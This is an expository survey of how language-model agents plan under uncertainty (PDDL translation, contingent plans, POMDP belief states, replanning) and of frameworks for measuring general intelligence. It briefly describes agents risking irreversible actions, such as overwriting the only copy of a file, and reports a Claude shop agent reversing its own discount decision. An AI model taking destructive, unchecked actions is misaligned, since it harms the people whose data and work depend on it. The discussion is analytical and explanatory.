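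In one kind of combination, the model writes a general program for a whole domain. Chen and colleagues had language models write Python programs that choose the next action in any state, and kept the program that did best on small practice problems. These programs solved 563 of 900 test problems in ten domains, compared with 557 for LAMA. They solved every problem in six domains and none in Floortile or Sokoban. Adding search where the programs did badly raised the total to 630. The model is needed only once per domain, to write the program, which then runs on an ordinary processor. However, some of the delivery plans were about a hundred times as long as LAMA's, partly because the program sometimes chose random actions that undid earlier ones.

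Like AlphaGo, some other systems combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) mentions several in which the network is a language model.

A third approach is to have the model translate a description in ordinary language into PDDL and leave the planning to a classical solver. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised GPT-5.4's success rate on four sets of standard planning problems from 7–49 per cent to 90–100 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97–99 per cent with or without the solver. On long Sokoban puzzles, success rose from about 13 to 34 per cent for GPT-5-mini and from 34 to 40 per cent for GPT-5, but fell from 78 to 20 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 76 to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Another language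 model graded many of the answers, and its grading of the same set of answers varied by up to 12 percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by running each plan in a simulator. The system writes the PDDL, runs a solver, has a language model look for faults in the resulting plan, and revises the PDDL as needed for up to 50 rounds. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 89.6 per cent of 106 problems, compared with 74.5 per cent when the same model planned directly and 45.3 per cent for an older translation method that follows a fixed sequence of steps. Direct planning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, while the combined system solved even the largest. Each system ran once per problem.

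The translation is the weak point of this approach, because the solver's guarantee covers only the problem as the model has written it. In one of Laule and colleagues' domains, a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs. The description does not state that the arm cannot take a ring from underneath another, and models often left this rule out of the PDDL. The solver then produced plans that satisfied the PDDL but that the arm could not carry out. When the researchers removed the step that looks for faults in the plan, success in this domain fell from 93 to 40 per cent. The model planning without a solver got 97 per cent.

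## Can artificial systems plan for contingencies?

A classical planner is given the parcel's location and the effects of every action. People often have to plan without this information. In 2016 the psychologists Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf devised a simple test of whether someone can prepare for two outcomes when only one will happen.

One test of whether children can plan for contingencies uses a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. An experimenter drops a ball into the top and secretly controls which of the two exits it falls from. The child watches a few drops, then gets 12 chances to catch the ball. The only way to be sure of catching it is to hold a hand under each exit. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future* (Redshaw, Leamy and colleagues, 2018) summarises the results. Most four-year-olds covered both exits from the first trial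 onwards. All the two-year-olds and many of the three-year-olds covered only one at first, and many of those who later covered both went back to covering one.

Clumsiness does not seem to explain this. Redshaw and colleagues also tested 32 children, aged about two and a half, on an apparatus with two separate tubes and dropped a ball down each. The children covered both exits much more often than they did with the forked tube, although the hand movements were the same.

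The task still tests two abilities at once, imagining both outcomes and finding an action that suits both. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe (2024) tried to separate them in *Three-year-olds’ ability to plan for mutually exclusive future possibilities*. Before the test, they showed some children videos of two adults, one covering both exits and the other covering one. Both adults caught the marble every time, so the children could not just copy the one who succeeded. After the videos, three-year-olds did about as well as four-year-olds. Three-year-olds may already be able to imagine both outcomes, but have trouble mainly with finding an action that suits both.

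Redshaw and Suddendorf also tested apes. Seed and Dickerson write in *Future thinking* that the apes did about as well as two-year-olds, and that those that covered both exits always went back to using one hand. A newer experiment casts doubt on the idea that only people can do this. In *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities*, Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026) fixed the tube to the bars of the room and set its ends further apart. Of 21 chimpanzees, 11 covered both ends at least once in their first session, four did so on at least half of their 18 trials, and one did so every time. Warren and colleagues admit that the chimpanzees may simply have been reaching for places where food comes out.

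### Four ways to cope with not knowing

Covering both exits is only one way to deal with an uncertain outcome. Planning researchers distinguish at least four:

- A *conformant* plan works whatever happens and needs no new information, like a hand under each exit.
- A *contingent* plan branches on what the agent observes, like the commuter's rule to walk to the station if the bus has not come by 8:21.
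- A *retry policy* repeats an action until it succeeds, as when someone keeps redialling a busy number. If each attempt has an even chance, ten failures in a row happen about once in a thousand times.
- *Replanning* means acting on the best guess as if it were true, and making a new plan when something contradicts it.

A conformant plan has to work whichever contingency occurs, and there may not be one, because nobody can be in two rooms at once. A contingent plan works only if an observation arrives in time to be useful. Retrying and replanning work only if mistakes are recoverable, so neither helps a child catch a particular ball. By the time the child sees which exit the ball comes from, it is too late to move a hand.

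### Searching for a plan with branches

Suppose a courier has to fetch a parcel from room A or room B, and has time to visit only one of them before the last van leaves. A register at the desk records which room the parcel is in. A program can find a contingent plan by AND-OR search, which alternates between two kinds of point. At an OR point the courier chooses an action, and one good action is enough. At an AND point the courier finds out what happened, and the plan has to cover every possibility. The search goes like this:

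1. Start from what the courier knows, which is that the parcel is in A or B.
2. Try going to A. If the parcel is there, the courier succeeds. If it isn't, the van leaves without it. An AND point needs every branch to succeed, so the program rejects this action, and it rejects going to B for the same reason.
3. Try reading the register. It will say "A" or "B", and the program searches separately from each report. After "A", going to A succeeds, and after "B", going to B succeeds.
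4. Since both branches succeed, reading the register is a good first action, and the search stops.

The program also abandons any branch that returns to an earlier state of knowledge, because otherwise it might keep adding steps to read the register without end. The finished plan is a small tree in which the first step is to read the register and the second is to go to the room listed there.

Larger trees soon become unmanageable. If the agent can observe either of two things at each of twenty steps, the plan may need about a million endings. The search also has to move through states of knowledge, which far outnumber states of the world. Each state of knowledge is a set of world states that the planner might be unable to tell apart. The delivery with one parcel, one van and three places had 12 world states, which form 4,095 such sets. With ten places and ten parcels, the number of sets has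 about 78 billion digits.

In 2004 Jussi Rintanen proved that when facts are hidden, deciding whether a guaranteed plan exists is 2-EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the number of steps grows roughly like 2^(2^n), where n is the size of the problem. That is about four billion steps for n = 5 and about 10^308 for n = 10. Mathematicians can prove that no fast general method exists for this kind of planning, whereas for classical planning that belief rests on an unproved conjecture. Some cases are still easy, including the courier's problem.

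### When is it worth checking?

AND-OR search in this form treats every possibility alike, however unlikely. When a mistake is only a nuisance, as it often is, the probabilities matter. Suppose the courier has plenty of time, the parcel is in A with probability 0.7, a trip to the wrong room wastes 10 minutes, and reading the register takes 2.

Going straight to A wastes 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes on average. Checking the register takes 2 minutes and, if the register is always right, prevents any wrong trip, so checking is better. If the probability that A is the right place were 0.8, going straight there would also waste 2 minutes on average, and above 0.8 it would be better not to check.

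Now suppose the register is right only 90 per cent of the time. Reading it takes 2 minutes, and following it carries a one-in-ten chance of wasting another 10. That averages 3 minutes in all, so the two plans tie. Imagine 100 such mornings. The parcel is in A on 70 of them, and the register wrongly lists it in B on 7 of those. It is in B on the other 30, and the register correctly lists it there on 27. An entry of "B" therefore lowers the courier's probability for A from 0.7 to 7/34, or about 0.21, while an entry of "A" raises it to about 0.95.

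These probabilities are the courier's belief state, meaning the probability an agent assigns to each possible state of the world, given what it has observed. A check is useful only if it could change what the agent does. If the courier had started at 0.95 for A, a report of "B" would have lowered the probability only to 0.68. The courier would still have gone to A, so checking the register would have been useless even if it took no time or effort.

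The general form of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It lists the possible states, actions and observations, and gives the reward or cost of each action in each state. It also gives two sets of probabilities, one for how actions change the state and one for what the agent will observe. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent never sees the state itself, so it updates its belief after each action in two steps:

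1. Predict. Allow for anything that may have changed. If a porter moves one in ten of the parcels in A to B while the courier is reading, the probability of A drops from 0.7 to 0.63.
2. Correct. Multiply each state's probability by the chance of the observation in that state, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the register is still 90 per cent reliable about where the parcel is now, a report of "B" leaves the probability of A at about 0.16.

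Skipping the first step would leave it at 0.21. This mistake is easy to make, and *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its algorithm contained it.

The belief state contains everything in the agent's history that matters for choosing the best action, so a POMDP becomes an ordinary decision problem in which the situations are beliefs. But probabilities vary continuously, so a program cannot list all the beliefs. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard even with a fixed number of steps. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

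Engineers therefore use approximations. In 2010, David Silver and Joel Veness published POMCP, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, as Go programs do. POMCP starts each simulated run from a state drawn at random from the belief, so in the courier's case about 70 runs in every 100 would start with the parcel in A.

### Look first, or guess and replan?

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) tests how language models plan when facts are hidden. In the main test, Coin Collector, the model has to reach a coin in a building of nine rooms. It knows which room holds the coin but not how the rooms connect.

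Some planners, instructed to be cautious, used only what they had observed and planned no further than, for example, the next unexplored room. Others had to guess the missing connections and write a complete route, and they replanned only when the simulator rejected a move. Some of the guessing planners also received statistics, such as that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86 per cent of cases. In another version, the model could choose between caution and guessing. The table gives averages per problem for two of the three models tested.

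| Strategy | DeepSeek-Flash: calls to the model | DeepSeek-Flash: failed attempts | Gemini-3-Flash: calls to the model | Gemini-3-Flash: failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4.23 | 0.03 | 4.43 | 0.09 |
| Committing, no statistics | 4.09 | 3.10 | 3.68 | 2.69 |
| Committing, with statistics | 2.47 | 1.47 | 2.51 | 1.51 |
| Model chooses, no statistics | 4.07 | 1.08 | 3.63 | 2.16 |
| Model chooses, with statistics | 2.48 | 1.32 | 2.47 | 1.47 |

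All of these planners reached the coin in at least 99 of 100 problems, so their success rates hardly differed. With statistics, the committing strategy took about 40 per cent fewer calls than the cautious one but had far more failures along the way.

Whether committing is better depends on how bad a failure is, as it did for the courier. With statistics, DeepSeek-Flash saved 1.76 calls per problem by committing but made 1.44 more failed attempts. Committing is therefore better only if a failed attempt is less bad than about 1.2 extra calls. Without statistics, committing saved only 0.14 calls and led to 3.07 more failures, which is rarely a worthwhile trade.

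The comparison is slightly unfair to the cautious planners, because they never received the statistics. A planner that used the statistics only to decide which room to explore first might have made fewer calls without many more failures. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

They also report that models treat stated probabilities almost as facts. This finding comes from a version of the test in which the model described the building in PDDL, the planning language, and a classical solver found the route. The models often included connections that they knew only from the statistics, especially the likely ones. This alone is weak evidence of a mistake, because classical PDDL cannot express "86 per cent". A model told to guess must either include a connection or leave it out, and including the likely ones is sensible.

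Gemini-3-Flash's errors are better evidence. When it had the statistics, it made 0.79 errors per problem that contradicted something it already knew, up from 0.47 without them. In some cases it put back a likely connection after discovering that the connection was not there, when a correct belief update would have reduced the connection's probability to zero. The statistics were accurate because the researchers had computed them from the test problems, so the experiment did not measure how much harm false statistics would do.

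The last two rows of the table come closest to showing whether models look before they act when nobody makes them. With statistics, both models behaved almost exactly like the committing planners. Without statistics, DeepSeek-Flash became much more careful and cut its failures by about two thirds, while Gemini-3-Flash still guessed most of the time. But the prompt mentioned both options, so these rows don't test what models do without a hint.

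The test also did not require fallback plans. A contingent plan for this building would include instructions such as "if there is no door to the east, go north". Both kinds of planner relied on replanning instead, the cautious ones after looking and the committing ones after guessing.

### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

Chattopadhayay and Halder, two independent researchers, argue that an agent's memory should be a belief state, a proper summary of its history, rather than the text record it usually works from. In their view, neither longer reasoning nor a longer record provides such a summary.

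The Tiger problem, one of their two test problems, illustrates what they mean. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. In the usual version, opening the reward's door gains 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 but produces a growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door at once loses 45 points on average. After one growl from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, but opening the right-hand door still loses 6.5 points on average, so an agent that opens it then has committed itself too early. After two growls from the left, the probability is 0.97, and opening the right-hand door gains about 6.7 points on average.

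An agent that has heard growls on the left, then left again, should have the same belief and do the same thing as one that has heard left, right, left, left, because a growl on the right cancels one on the left. But the two records are different texts, and a language model may respond to them differently.

The Belief-State Engine is a separate program that updates the probabilities by the two steps above and shows the language model only the updated probabilities, not the record. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested it on the Tiger problem and on a simulated attack on a computer network, comparing it with six alternatives, including ordinary language-model agents, an agent that described its beliefs in words, and POMCP. They report that the engine improved the agent's score, the accuracy of its probabilities and the consistency of its choices on both tasks, and that the effect also appeared with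 an open-weights model.

These gains depend on the engine having a correct model of the problem from the start, including figures such as the 85 per cent, and an agent in a real job seldom has such a model. When it does, a conventional POMDP solver can choose the actions too, so the language model may not be needed. The mathematical guarantee establishes only that the belief is enough information for choosing the best action, and the language model can still choose a bad one.

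Their diagnosis may still be right. The full record contains the information needed to work out the belief, as they acknowledge, but the model has to infer it again from raw text at every step. It may be more useful to have the language model suggest possibilities and another program calculate their probabilities. Huang and colleagues mention a system of this kind, Tru-POMDP, which generates hypotheses about unseen objects and then searches over beliefs.

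### Can fast replanning replace branching plans?

An agent with a million-branch plan will follow only one branch, so most of the work of preparing the others is wasted. It seems better to wait for a surprise and then plan for it. FF-Replan, the program that won the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, did this. It ignored the probabilities, planned as if each action would have a single definite outcome, and planned again whenever the outcome was different.

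In 2007 Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux described a simple problem that defeats this approach. Someone is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. If they call for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back. If they climb down without it, they have a 40 per cent chance of a fatal fall. A planner that assumes the most likely outcome of each action will choose climbing down, because that plan is shorter than calling for help first. Replanning faster would not help, because no new plan can save the person after a fatal fall.

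A planner of this kind also has no reason to look before it acts. If it assumes that the parcel is in A, reading the register seems to waste 2 minutes. Suppose a wrong trip wastes 100 minutes instead of 10. Going straight to A now wastes 30 minutes on average, while reading and following the register, which is right 90 per cent of the time, wastes 12. The planner will still go straight to A, because it assumes that the wrong trip never happens.

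Coin Collector cannot reveal this weakness. When the simulator rejects a move, the model stays where it was and tries again, so each mistake adds only one more attempt. Huang and colleagues recommend caution where failures are costly or irreversible, as in automating a laboratory procedure, but have not yet tested this advice in such settings.

Replanning can therefore replace most branches of a plan, but an agent still has to think ahead before an irreversible step. It can consider the possible results of its next action, check the facts or prepare a fallback if any result could not be undone, and improvise the rest. To do this, it has to know which steps are irreversible, and that depends on how well it models the world. An agent about to overwrite a file, for example, can look for another copy with a single command, but it first has to realise that there may not be one.

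## Do the separate capacities add up to general intelligence?

An agent that stops before overwriting the only copy of a file uses several capacities together. It has to recognise what the file is, predict what would be lost, plan a check and remember the result. Researchers mostly test these capacities separately, but a system could pass every test and still overwrite the file. It also has to pass information between the capacities and use them to correct one another's mistakes.

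Suppose a camera program at the commuter's stop labels 90 per cent of buses "bus", but also 5 per cent of lorries. If lorries are nineteen times as common as buses on this road, then out of 2,000 of these vehicles the program will correctly label 90 buses and mislabel 95 lorries, so the label "bus" will be wrong slightly more often than it is right. At a time when buses and lorries are equally likely, the same label is right about 95 per cent of the time. Interpreting the label therefore requires a prediction, from outside the camera program, of how likely a bus is. The labels should also be used to correct that prediction. If a bus keeps appearing when none is expected, the prediction should change, and the plan should change with it.

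Current systems sometimes fail to make these connections. In Anthropic's shop trial, for example, Claude decided to end the staff discount but soon began offering it to customers again.

### Ten abilities on one scale

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure general intelligence in AI systems. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities. These come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of human test results. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another and, to a lesser extent, on tests of reasoning. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to group tests whose scores rise and fall together, and they interpret each group as a broad ability.

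Each ability counts for 10 points, and 100 points would mean AGI. The scores below date from October 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
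| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The storage tests measure whether a model can recall things like an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or the topic of yesterday's conversation, and both models scored zero. Retrieval is a separate ability because it concerns what a model learned in training. Both models could produce ideas and names quickly, but they often made up facts.

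These totals are a poor guide to the models of 2026. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on a small test of adaptation, in which the player has to work out a hidden sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", but GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of far more complicated games. Hendrycks and colleagues also specify tasks without tying them to a fixed set of questions. This makes the test harder to train for but leaves room for judgement, so two graders may reach different totals.

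### Average or weakest part?

An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system that scores 90 per cent on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth averages 81 per cent, even if the tenth is memory. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, would build the penalty into the total. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. Fourati places it in a family of means:

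score = (average of sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score for ability i, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises weaknesses even more. For nine abilities at 90 and one at 10, the three means are 82, 72 and 50. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a combined score of 7 per cent and GPT-5 24 per cent.

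Scores near zero seriously distort the geometric mean. If nine abilities are at 90, raising the tenth from 0 to 1 adds 0.1 to the average but lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 57. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have halved that score. The combined score is less sensitive to this choice.

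Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scores 10 to 18 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to 24 per cent than to its ordinary average. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of general intelligence are not on the same scale.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues against weighting the capacities equally. Memory should count for more than speed, because a slow system can still learn over time, while one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. Yet Reynolds's illustrative weights, which rest largely on human test data, give memory storage only 7 per cent and reasoning 14 per cent. Applying these weights to the scores in the table raises GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64. Human data probably understate the importance of storage. Nearly everyone who takes these tests can form new memories, so the data show how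 differences in memory correlate with other differences between people, but not what happens to a mind that has no lasting memory.

Reynolds also proposes testing whether abilities last, which would reveal more than a new set of weights. A model might score 70 per cent on reasoning today and 30 per cent on similar problems tomorrow in a new session. Evaluators would repeat the tests after a delay and under altered conditions, check whether the system retained what they had taught it, and see whether its errors declined with practice. One proposed measure needs care because it uses the correlation between the old and new scores, so a system whose scores had all halved would still get a perfect mark for stability.

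### Can a tool replace an ability?

Neither the average nor the geometric mean seems right in general, judging by people with one severe deficit. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. Two years later his IQ was 112, above average, but he needed care for the rest of his life. An average would have made him look almost unimpaired, and a geometric mean would have put him near zero.

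How much a missing ability reduces a system's performance depends on how many tasks need it. Suppose that 30 tasks in 100 require lasting memory, and a system without it completes 90 per cent of the others. It will complete 63 tasks, far fewer than the 81 expected from its average but far more than none.

A tool can partly make up for a weak capacity. For example, developers use very long inputs to compensate for the lack of lasting memory and search engines to compensate for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make systems look more general than they are. Long inputs take a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention, and do not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

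The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended the opposite view in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. Their argument requires that Otto has the notebook within reach, trusts it and routinely consults it.

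We can test an agent's notes against the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a good external record can replace much of memory. But an agent can look up only what it realises it needs. People often remember something relevant without trying, as when seeing a closed street reminds them of last week's detour. Notes can fully replace memory only if the harness can also bring up relevant notes that the agent hasn't looked for.

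### DeepMind's ten faculties

The Google DeepMind framework of March 2026 would give credit for good notes, because it evaluates whole systems by what they accomplish. Burnell and colleagues recognise that this can make it unclear what a test measures. If a system is allowed to search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer tests its memory. They therefore recommend that people taking the same test have the same tools.

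Their framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and suppressing unhelpful responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several basic faculties to work together. The evaluation has three stages:

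1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions and independent checks.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary education.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of those people whom the system outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. This standard is higher than it sounds, because most people would fall below the median on at least one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. They are related, so the true share is larger.

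The profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests are not good enough to build profiles of real systems. They find large gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and many of the better tests are public, so models may have trained on them. To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind opened a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of these four faculties and of executive functions, with entries due by 16 April. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an entrant, zxsimon, says his team won the prize for executive functions.

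Others have used the list of faculties without comparing their systems with people. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes a program that regulates an agent's simulated emotions. It reports that the agent reacted less strongly to social stress in 15 of 16 cases. This may show that the program helps, but the paper notes that the result falls "short of a human-baselined score".

Even a complete profile would not show how the faculties work together on a job, because most of the tasks are meant to isolate one faculty. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how each faculty relates to practical performance, and that nobody should deploy a system without also testing it on the work it will do.

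### Joining the parts by design

Some researchers started with the connections between capacities and designed cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a fixed arrangement of memories and processes meant to serve every task, with only the knowledge changing. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) lists ACT-R and Soar among the main examples of the past four decades.

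John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the early 1980s. It keeps its goal and the current facts in a working memory, and rules that match them suggest what to do. Suppose it is 8:21, no bus has come, and the rules suggest both waiting and walking to the station:

1. Soar finds no rule that prefers either action. It calls this an impasse.
2. It sets itself the subgoal of choosing between them.
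3. It works through what would follow from each and finds that only walking gets the commuter to the office by nine.
4. It walks, and stores a new rule that prefers walking in this situation.

When Soar lacks the knowledge to proceed, it reaches an impasse and creates a goal to resolve it. Soar then plans how to meet that goal and learns a new rule from the result. The next time it faces the same situation, the rule applies at once and no impasse occurs.

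ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, connects memory to goals in another way. Each stored fact has an activation, which determines how quickly and reliably the system can recall it. Its basic level is

activation = ln(Σ 1/√t)

where each t is the time since one use of the fact. A fact last used 100 seconds ago, and never before that, gets ln 0.1, or −2.3. A fact used 100, 25 and 4 seconds ago gets ln 0.8, or −0.2, so it comes to mind more easily. Facts related to the current goal receive extra activation, so the goal affects what the system remembers.

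Soar programs flew hundreds of simulated missions in an American military exercise in 1997, and ACT-R models predict how long people take over many laboratory tasks. But people had to supply most of the knowledge in Soar and ACT-R as symbols and rules, so both had the same limits as other symbolic AI.

A language model in a harness has some of the same parts as Soar. Its input serves as a working memory, its files as a long-term memory, and the harness's loop as the cycle of choosing and acting. It also has far more knowledge than anyone wrote into Soar, but nothing guarantees that these parts are connected. A language model can produce an answer whether or not it has enough knowledge, so nothing corresponds to Soar's impasse unless the model itself detects the problem. Its conclusions are lost unless the model or the harness saves them, and a saved note has no effect until something loads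 it back into the input. Developers can add these steps, but then the system's generality depends partly on how well they anticipated what it would need.

### Which missing parts have researchers measured?

Akinrele and colleagues propose to restore such connections with a design that joins perception, memory, reasoning, self-monitoring, action and learning in a loop. The design is conceptual, so it is not yet evidence that building systems this way would help. Their survey of 15 gaps is more useful. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 requirements, examines six in depth and describes the other 17 as candidates.

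Several of the proposed gaps are based on measured failures. Akinrele and colleagues cite Belief-R, a test of whether a model changes its conclusion when new information undermines it. Many models were unreliable at this, and those that revised their conclusions more readily often did so when they should not have. Other studies found that rewording a question could change a model's stated confidence without changing how often it was right. Researchers have also edited single facts in a model's weights and found that related knowledge became distorted or inconsistent. All three failures concern connections between pieces of knowledge. The survey summarises its studies in prose and does not compare models on a common scale, so it is better evidence that these gaps have existed than of how wide they are now.

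The evidence on understanding other people is more mixed. Bakshi reports that in a 2024 study, GPT-4 matched or beat people on most tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. Another study that year found that models did much worse when researchers reworded such questions. The two studies are compatible, because a model can do well on the standard versions without having a skill that carries over to reworded ones.

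Some gaps concern how a system is built. Akinrele and colleagues list as limitations that memory remains outside the model and that agents have no drives of their own. Both are true of most current agents, but storing memory outside the model affects performance only if the system then fails to use it. The lack of drives raises Jaeger's question of whose goals an agent pursues, which is separate from how well it pursues them.

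Other requirements rest mainly on a philosophical account of what thinking or meaning is. One is symbol grounding, which requires a system's words to be connected to the things they stand for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system without it to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Bakshi follows Harnad in arguing that training on images doesn't solve the problem, because the model encodes images statistically too. If so, a model could describe every picture correctly and still lack grounding, and tests of what it can do could not show whether it has grounding.

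Bakshi also argues that a general intelligence must be able to take part in institutions such as the law. This requires skills that researchers could test, such as following rules that change over time. But Bakshi acknowledges that the argument does not identify a specific feature that current systems lack, and that human intelligence is the only example from which to draw such requirements. Other general minds may not need everything that people need.

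Bakshi's central claim is that progress on one requirement will not carry over to the others. Bakshi would count one prediction as failed if scores for symbol grounding and causal reasoning had a rank correlation above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models tested within a year. A correlation that high would show that the two scores move together, but not that they measure the same thing. Vocabulary and reasoning are different abilities in people, yet they correlate, and more training could likewise improve two separate abilities in a model at once.

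Bakshi cites OpenAI's o3 as an example of gains that did not carry over. It scored about 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, but similar models scored far lower on ARC-AGI-2, which appeared three months later. The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest has since risen from 24 to 91 per cent, so the shortfall looks temporary. Bakshi has better evidence in a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning produced large gains on the kinds of task a model had practised but inconsistent gains elsewhere. The study measured a weakness in how skills transfer, but it concerns one training method and does not establish that general intelligence has 23 separate requirements.
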